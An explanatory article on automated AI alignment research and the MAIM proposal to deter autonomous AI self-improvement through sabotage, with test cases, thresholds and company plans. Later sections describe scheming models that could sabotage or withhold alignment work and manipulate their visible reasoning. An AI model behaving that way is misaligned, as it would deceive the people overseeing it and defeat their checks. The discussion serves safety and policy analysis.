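# Automated alignment research and the proposed red line on AI systems that develop AI

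## Two answers to the prospect of AI systems that do AI research

Automated alignment research is the use of AI systems to study how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when people cannot check everything they do. The leading AI companies plan to automate much of this work because AI is speeding up all AI research, and safety work done at a human pace would fall behind. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal for how rival states might deter one another in AI, treats the same automation as a danger. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance or risks a loss of control, and it regards AI research that runs without people as a route to both. A company that automates its safety research as a precaution could therefore give a rival government a reason to attack its data centres.

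### How AI research works

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts little by little until the model produces good text, code or images. Research on such models follows a cycle. A researcher has an idea, for instance that a different mix of training text would teach a model arithmetic sooner, and writes the code to try it. The experiment runs on specialised chips, usually with a small model, because a full-sized training run is too expensive for an untested idea. Ideas that work are used to train the next large model. The developer then evaluates what that model can do and how it behaves, and the results suggest new ideas. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that introduced MAIM, write that leading AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers or data. A serious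 AI project therefore needs large buildings full of equipment, which a rival can find and damage.

A model is trained in two broad stages. It first learns from its main body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. In this stage, people or other models may score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model may also practise on problems that a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds such models.

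Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to work faster or more cheaply. It differs from alignment research in its aim, but the daily work can look much the same. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model flatters its users might write a test for flattery, retrain several small models with different feedback, and see which flatters least. A capabilities researcher who wants a model to write better code would use a coding test instead and otherwise do the same things, very likely with the same software and chips. Much of both kinds of work happens in post-training.

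AI systems have been part of this cycle for years. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. AI's share of the work has grown, and in September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that Claude leads 26% of its model research and development. By "leads" the company meant that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising. This trend might end in what is usually called recursive self-improvement, though Fortune notes that companies define the term differently. Some apply it to any use of AI feedback in improving a model, which has already happened. Others reserve it for AI that pursues the improvement with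 full autonomy, and MAIM concerns this stricter sense.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated research could advance AI capabilities faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a halt. They argued that no company or country will slow down alone and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

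The developers' answer is to have automated researchers work on safety as well as capabilities, so that both benefit from the acceleration. The MAIM proposal relies instead on rival states to slow the acceleration.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI when the three published their paper in March 2025. They took their model from nuclear strategy. Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a response so damaging that the other side decides not to act. Under mutual assured destruction, each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither has reason to strike. The threat under MAIM is narrower. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect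 its rivals to disable the project.

The timing also differs. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already begun, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Sabotage under MAIM has to come before the rival finishes, so a government must detect a research programme, work out its purpose and judge how far along it is. Most of the difficulties over automated safety research arise from having to make these judgements.

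The case for expecting sabotage rests on two fears about a state that tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The first is that the state succeeds and keeps control of the AI. It may then gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, a lead so large that it could dictate terms to everyone else. They distinguish this from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, which would leave nuclear deterrence intact. A monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps through sensors that reveal every hidden submarine or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. The second fear is that the state loses control of the AI and people can no longer correct or stop it, which would endanger all states. A rival has reason to stop the project in either case, so it need not decide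 which outcome is likelier.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". It argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence quickly enough to give its owner a monopoly, but that a state running one at full speed would most probably lose control. It also argues that fear alone probably would not hold governments back. Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Officials in an AI race, the paper suggests, might tolerate a risk above ten per cent if the alternative were falling behind. The paper is also sceptical of a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the very capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

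They cite precedents from the early nuclear age, when Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, so the episodes show that a rival's approaching breakthrough can make prevention tempting, but not that states will act on the temptation.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the actions a state would take as an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most violent. The first step is espionage on a developer's staff, messages and buildings. The second is covert sabotage, in which an insider or hacker tampers with the training data or weights so that the finished model performs poorly for no obvious reason. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power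 supply, then physical attacks on the buildings, which the paper describes as probably unnecessary, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that states explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war, and that large data centres be built far from cities.

The lower steps fit poorly with deterrence. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which the paper counts as useful cover for an attacker. But a developer that blames a failed run on a software fault learns nothing about what its rival will not tolerate. Covert sabotage can delay a project, but it doesn't deter the next one unless the developer at least suspects sabotage.

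A red line is an activity that a state threatens, openly or implicitly, to answer with force or sabotage. In their chapter on deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues direct the threat at "destabilizing" AI projects and want to spare data centres that only run consumer services. Many AI projects fall between these two, including the work of an AI company's safety laboratory.

### A line that no government has drawn

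According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", and a later heading calls it the default regime. Elsewhere the paper says more cautiously that such a form of deterrence "could emerge" and that states are "already approaching" it. The summary in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, published by Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, describes MAIM as a regime that the authors "propose".

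Part of the descriptive claim is sound. Large data centres are vulnerable to hackers, disloyal staff and missiles, and burying them would take years longer and cost far more. But deterrence also requires a threat that the target knows about and believes, and the authors themselves write that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A reader's comment beneath the newsletter relays the writer Robert Wright's objection that, if the forecasts of AI progress are right, a rational adversary of the United States should already have begun sabotaging American projects, and no such campaign is apparent. Secret sabotage would be hard to see, but a threat that nobody has voiced or visibly carried out is weak evidence that deterrence is working.

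No government appears to have publicly threatened to respond to automated AI research with sabotage or force. News reports up to early December 2026 contain no such threat, but a government could hold such a policy in secret, and English-language coverage might miss a statement in a Chinese official document.

Governments have addressed related issues. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The statement comes closest to drawing a line when it asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", a much milder response than sabotage. It does not mention automated research, and neither the United States nor China was among the original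 signatories.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the United States and China would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and open a channel for serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement covers the military use of AI but not its development. An incident channel would help states trying to keep sabotage from turning into war, but neither side has presented it as part of a deterrence regime.

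Some American legislators want to restrict automated AI research in the United States. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, described a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban models from recursively improving themselves until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. A broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright and pause the most advanced AI development until new rules are in place. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass Congress. Both bills rely on criminal law. Khanna's would also have the administration seek enforceable agreements and export controls to deter China from building dangerous AI.

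People outside government have mostly appealed for restraint. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil-society groups released during the UN General Assembly, urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted states to press companies to limit it at once, until research has made it safe. Companies, however, intend to have AI systems do a large part of that research. Talk of force has come from private citizens. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a report in which an Obama-era former national security adviser called on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development.

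As of December 2026, the conflict is between companies' plans and a proposal by three authors. No state has publicly drawn a line that developers cross by running automated alignment researchers. The conflict would become practical if a government adopted the proposal, or simply began to behave as its authors predict. Whether the companies could then carry out their plans depends on three questions.

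Exempting automated safety research from the red line raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can distinguish it from other AI research done by AI. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, addresses the related problem of how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. The second is whether states could exempt safety work without opening a loophole for everything else. The third is whether a suspicious rival could verify that an exempted laboratory was doing what it had declared. The proposal sets a demanding standard for verification, since Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. An exemption would therefore protect a laboratory only to the extent that rivals believed its account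 of its work.

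## What the red line forbids

Hendrycks and colleagues define an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. They prefer the term to "recursive self-improvement", which suggests a single program editing itself, because they mean a population of AI systems that together design the next generation. They use "intelligence explosion" for what a recursion might cause if each round came quickly and the gains did not soon level off. The red line applies to the recursion because a state that waited for the explosion would act too late.

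### A million researchers and a tenfold speedup

The paper illustrates the idea with an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a person. Its developer then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers. The claim that follows is much more modest. Even if the recursion sped up AI development only tenfold, it would fit a decade of progress into a year.

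The two figures are so far apart because research needs chips to test ideas as well as labour, and copying the researchers does not provide more chips. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If L is labour and C is computing power, the rate at which a laboratory discovers better algorithms in this model is proportional to √L × √C. With C fixed, a tenfold rise in that rate requires a hundredfold rise in L.

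In a laboratory that already employs 1,000 researchers, the fleet in the illustration would multiply labour by about 1,000 and the rate of discovery by about 32, so a tenfold speedup looks cautious. Other effects would reduce this gain. Cotra points out that each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that many copies of one model would supply the variety of ideas that recursive self-improvement needs.

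A tenfold speedup would matter a good deal between close rivals. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, questioned whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, reply that a recursion could carry the leader far ahead before the other side caught up. At ten times the old pace, a developer that starts its recursion three months before its rival makes two and a half years of ordinary progress before the rival begins.

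### What the definition leaves open

"Fully autonomous" can't mean that people have no part in an AI project, because they always will, even if they only pay for the electricity and decide to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a recursion as a process in which human oversight would be "minimal" rather than absent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, uses "autonomous" when AI systems do much of the work with limited human direction. It adds that anyone using the term must specify how much people are involved and where, but the MAIM definition specifies neither.

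Suppose a fleet of AI agents proposes 500 changes to the next model every day, and one engineer approves them all in a morning. The engineer is formally in charge, but the research runs almost exactly as it would without them. If one person's approval were enough to rule out "full autonomy", any developer could evade the red line by hiring one person to approve changes. If people instead had to understand every change, some of today's work might already count as autonomous.

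The definition also sets no minimum size for the group of AIs. The original illustration has 10,000 copies, and Hendrycks and Khoja write of a "huge fleet of AIs". Size matters to the fear behind the red line, since ten agents on a few rented chips will not outpace a national AI programme. But the number of agents would be a poor threshold, because a developer with enough chips can go from ten agents to ten thousand in an afternoon. A limit on the computing power available to the agents would be harder to evade.

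Much of what AI systems do for AI research counts as "research and development" but not as "designing the next generation". The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that researchers use the language of self-improvement for models that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output and agents that rewrite their own code, as well as for systems that conduct AI research. According to Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the Gemini model to propose algorithms, keeps those that do best in automatic tests, and has improved data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training. These improvements can make the next model cheaper or bring it sooner, even though AlphaEvolve does not design the model.

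The definition ignores the purpose of the research, so it makes no exception for safety work. AI systems that design a more honest successor would still fall under it. This is defensible if the concern is loss of control, because developers could lose control of recursive self-improvement as easily when they pursue it for safety as when they pursue it for capability.

### Four test cases

**In Case A, people direct coding agents.** Engineers decide what to build, agents write and run the code, and the engineers review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now work this way. They produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI may have gone further. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner,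 2026) cites an employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct. Case A falls outside the definition because Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a recursion with AI-assisted research of this kind.

**In case B, a small team of agents runs alignment experiments on small open models.** Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so this work needs no access to a company's most advanced systems. The agents choose what to test, run the experiments and analyse the results, as some agents already do. If nobody directs them, the short definition, "fully autonomous AI research and development", covers case B. The fuller description does not, because case B involves no large population of agents and no next generation of AI systems. The sensible reading is that case B falls outside the red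 line, because experiments on small open models do not by themselves produce a monopoly or a system beyond control. A government with only the short definition could still conclude that the red line forbids it.

**Case C: agents post-train the next frontier model to behave better.** The agents decide which behaviours to correct, write the training material, run the training and test the outcome. It is unclear whether the definition covers this. The agents do not design the whole model, but post-training shapes its skills as well as its behaviour, and the result is the next generation the company will release. Case C is assisted research if people choose the goals and understand the changes they approve, but if the agents do all of it alone, one stage of recursive AI development is already under way.

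**Case D: a large fleet designs the next model without people.** This is the activity the proposal describes, and it crosses the line on any reading, even if the fleet is instructed to make the new model as safe as possible.

### The defence of an imprecise line

Several critics objected that MAIM lacks clear thresholds and therefore cannot deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it has one, since sabotage would clearly be warranted against a huge fleet of AIs engineering the next generation with full autonomy, but this example settles only case D.

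Hendrycks and Khoja's more important answer is that deterrence does not need exact thresholds. It works by shaping a rival's sense of risk, which a state can do with deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks as well as with precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that much of the law relies on loose standards such as "reasonable", while tax law, which mostly avoids them, is particularly fragile. They accept that a line can be too vague. If a state threatened to attack any project that reached "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a rival would not know what to avoid.

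The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. A state gives up nothing of value by staying well away from attacks on another country's power grid, but a careful developer has good reason to do some of the research near the AI line, including case C. Ambiguity would either discourage that research or, if developers went ahead anyway, weaken the threat. The point about tax law is stronger, because a developer that knew exactly where the line lay could build right up to it, with a vast fleet and one token engineer. Better drafting alone can't remove either the evasion that a precise line invites or the risk that a vague one poses to useful work.

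David Abecassis raised a different objection, that rivals could not respond in time if a recursion ran its course in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. If that interval proved too short, they say, states that could see into one another's projects could agree on earlier red lines with wider margins. This fallback is sensible, but it would move the line away from case D and towards cases C and B. A government that expects a faster recursion therefore has reason to forbid more safety research.

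Other critics worried about mistakes. Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and colleagues warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that a rival's progress is hard to observe and could jump suddenly. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute these dangers to any race for superintelligence, and they are right that the dangers would remain without MAIM. But an imprecise red line adds another, because a laboratory can't know whether a rival government means to tolerate its work, even if that government has good intelligence about what the laboratory is doing.

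Talks between governments could supply some of that information, and Hendrycks and Khoja want those talks to be detailed and ongoing. If talks failed, they would use the first, limited acts of sabotage to show a state that it had crossed the line. They also say deterrence can work when nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a state that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't learn from it that it crossed the line.

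### Other ways of drawing the line

*The Last AI Built by Humans* (Duan and colleagues, September 2026) offers an alternative from China that divides self-improvement into five levels. The 35 researchers behind it include some at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises the levels. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what the model learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the process of improvement itself.

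The levels describe which decisions people have handed over, which is more informative than classing a project as autonomous or not, but they do not measure danger. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into the five levels and placed 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Some published research would therefore already cross a red line drawn at Level 5, although The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains over successive generations of models remain an open problem. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and similar agents, places its own improvement loop at the first three levels, and no government would attack a data centre to stop that kind of work. Even at Level 5, people may still set the objectives, control access to resources and veto a release, although the phrase "fully autonomous" seems to rule out that degree of control.

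*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced an $875,000 programme by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to develop governance frameworks and control mechanisms. Krystal Jackson, who leads the programme, asks which configurations of self-improving AI call for stronger safeguards than routine development does. A threshold for those safeguards could depend on how a laboratory has set up its agents, for instance on whether they can start a large training run unaided. Inspectors could check that more easily than they could judge autonomy in general. Crossing the threshold would trigger a duty to take precautions, a far milder consequence than sabotage.

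A red line can restrict some research without banning it. Huxiu published a Chinese commentator's proposal, which is not government policy, that sets different rules for each level of automation. Ordinary assistance would need no extra restrictions. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. Those that form their own hypotheses or change their own structure would face limits on resources and compulsory outside testing. A system that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The proposal would forbid full self-improvement without supervision in principle, and require an international assessment for any experiment at that level.

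The table applies the three most specific scales to the test cases. The placements are interpretations, since none of the scales addresses these cases directly.

| Case | Hendrycks and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Huxiu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people direct coding agents | Outside | Level 1, or 2 if agents also diagnose faults | No extra restrictions, or isolation and logs |
| B: small team, small open models | Probably outside | Level 2, if work on other models counts | Resource limits and outside testing |
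| C: agents post-train the next frontier model | Unclear; depends on human direction | Level 3 | Outside testing, or licence and audits |
| D: large fleet designs the next model | Inside | At least Level 3; Level 5 only if the fleet can redesign the process | Forbidden without supervision |

Case D need not reach Level 5. A huge fleet of AI systems could produce the result that Hendrycks and colleagues fear by following a fixed procedure very quickly. A student's small program might qualify for Level 5 if it rewrites its own method of improvement.

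AI companies set their own thresholds for automated AI research, based partly on speed and cost. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI classes fully automated AI research as "Critical", and its policy is to halt development at that level until it has defined adequate safeguards. One indicator is sustained improvement from one model generation to the next in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. OpenAI's threshold and MAIM's red line thus cover nearly the same activity, but OpenAI's policy relies on the company to stop itself, while MAIM relies on rival states to intervene.

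### How far practice has come

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence of how close any company has come to these lines. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

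METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this lower result may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

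A faster pace alone does not show that AI is the cause. METR guessed, again with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

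Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even the public trend is hard for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate. The steadier acceleration appears once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

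The assessment also shows that people can dispute whether a numerical threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, plausibly because AI has automated research. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on either document, thinks the doubling has now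 happened. If a company and an outside evaluator with access to its data can disagree over such a small difference, two hostile governments relying on satellite photographs and stolen emails would probably not be able to settle the question.

AI can greatly speed up research without doing it autonomously. Cotra estimates that a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. That is a huge change, but it still involves human researchers. Claude leads 26% of model research at Anthropic, under supervision, which also suggests case A with some of the later cases mixed in. The MAIM definition does not forbid such research, however fast it goes.

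Salvaggio doubts that the remaining distance will be short. Benchmarks favour tasks whose answers a computer can mark, and developers train their models on the same kind of task. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received the research questions behind unpublished papers and had to design, run and evaluate their own studies. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents could engineer the experiments but did badly at the rest, and they kept going when an approach had plainly failed. This is good evidence that agents at that time could not run a research programme alone, but weaker evidence about later models.

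The trend is toward more automation. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This extrapolation could fail, particularly if the last tasks are the hardest to automate. If it holds, governments have about a year to decide how they would treat case C.

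## What developers plan to automate, and why

In July 2023, twenty months before the MAIM proposal appeared, OpenAI set up a team to automate alignment research. It gave Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

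The team aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", give it vast amounts of computing power, and then align more capable systems in stages. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said that people would train the automated researcher and then ask it "to figure out how to align superintelligence". They would first have to make sure that the researcher itself was aligned. To do this, OpenAI proposed having AI systems help people judge the researcher's work and search for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them.

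The team lasted ten months. Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that products had come before safety, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research, according to Fortune (2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised. One of them said that OpenAI had not explained whether the promise meant 20% or 5% each year for four years.

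OpenAI never gave the plan the resources, so this history is poor evidence about whether the plan could work. It is better evidence that a company can word a safety commitment so loosely that nobody can hold the company to it.

### Dates for an automated researcher

OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, set new target dates of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI now gives the second date as March 2028.

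The planned system's job had also changed, from alignment research in the 2023 team's plan to advancing deep learning in general. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) presents safety as one of the new system's uses: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." A system that OpenAI builds to meet this goal will also be a capabilities researcher from the start.

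On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, a research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is plausible by that definition. In mid-August OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day its research staff worked. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, said in The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* that he would choose its GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks.

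But OpenAI supplied both the definition and the measurements, and its intern needs a lot of help. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks that would take several days presumably need more help. Fortune (2026) noted that high-level planning is still a minimal share of the work researchers hand over to AI.

It is less clear how independent the 2028 researcher would be. Harvey took the goal to be an AI that carries out entire research projects by itself, while OpenAI writes of a system working "under human supervision". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says he wants to work on alignment with the automated researcher while "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Nobody at OpenAI claims to have found those ways, and the company admits that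 it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned models.

Anthropic describes a similar path without giving dates. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an April experiment in which agents devised and ran their own studies, though people still chose the problem and how to score it. The company concluded that "human oversight remains essential". By August it was considering a larger role for Claude, writing that "we might want Claude to directly align its stronger successors" once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people.

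Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's June forecast that each version of Claude could build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic expects that people would then mostly oversee and check a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. It is least certain about what would happen to alignment. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might grow as each one builds the next, until people lost control.

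Google DeepMind gives automation a smaller role. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) contrast their approach with OpenAI's and call automation "a way to accelerate alignment research, rather than as the primary aim". They focus mainly on methods that developers can apply to current models. In one, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and a person judges between them. Shah and colleagues set no date for an automated researcher, though they think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They also accept that if AI speeds up AI research, work on reducing the risks "must also ultimately be significantly accelerated through AI assistance".

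Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their group used to avoid day-to-day work on Gemini because current models seemed a poor guide to future risks. The group now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because near-future Gemini models might "directly drive recursive AI research". Models doing that research would already need to be aligned.

### How one model would help align the next

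At all three companies, people direct the research for now, but they will find it harder to check the work once the models are better researchers than they are. The usual answer is bootstrapping, in which people check a model they can still understand, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and then use the stronger one to help align its own successor.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a precise version of this plan in order to criticise it. The plan starts with Agent 0, a model that is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to find ways to align Agent 1 and to estimate the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work, partly on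 the same research for Agent 2. People delegate more in each round.

The best-known case for trying this is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Carlsmith borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP", after the "minimum viable product" in software, for an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could therefore build an alignment MVP first, and would then have much faster help with the remaining work. An alignment MVP might also make an aligned superintelligence achievable if people could not build one unaided.

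Carlsmith also doubts that a lack of ability will be the obstacle, because any AI able to cause a loss of control could probably do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. The difficulty is getting that research from it safely, and each step of the plan for doing so depends on something that could fail.

The plan depends on Agent 0 being trustworthy, because a scheming model could sabotage the research or, as Carlsmith warns, withhold good work it could do. People have a reasonable chance of catching this today because current models often reveal their intentions in their written reasoning. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this reasoning is "progressively diminishing", partly because models are getting better at manipulating it and partly because they can do more without writing anything down. A developer that wants a trustworthy Agent 0 therefore has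 some reason to begin early.

Each new model must also be only slightly stronger than the last, or the old one will not be able to do the research. Shah and colleagues think this is likely because they expect AI capabilities to rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. But they do not assume that capabilities will rise smoothly over calendar time. If automated research delivered a new model every few weeks, people would have only weeks to check each one, even if each step were small.

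The checking step draws the most criticism. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, which anyone can check. Some is ordinary science, which people judge by experiments or mathematical proof. The rest is conceptual, and people can judge it only by thinking about it, which has rarely produced agreement in philosophy and futurism. Much alignment research is ordinary science, so Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating that part. The agents could then run enormous numbers of experiments on better ways to check the conceptual part.

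Staff at what is now the AI Security Institute had already questioned how much experiments can show. In *Automation collapse*, a post from October 2024, they consider an AI that invents new alignment methods while people look only at how the resulting models perform in tests. Good results are reassuring only if the tests would have caught an unsafe model. To explain why they would have, people must account for the AI researcher, the setting it works in and the tests. The title's "collapse" refers to the fact that this explanation is a safety argument for the whole scheme, just like the one people would write for a method they had designed themselves.

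A developer could avoid the collapse by having the AI explain why its method works and checking the explanation, but people would then have to follow new and possibly very difficult science. Or the developer could trust the AI to know when it is right, but that would mean assuming more than is reasonable at the start of the process. According to the post, automation might still bring much faster progress within a scheme that people understand, but people would have to show that the scheme is safe. The post also recommends asking whether a simpler scheme, with a weaker model and less freedom for it, would do the same job.

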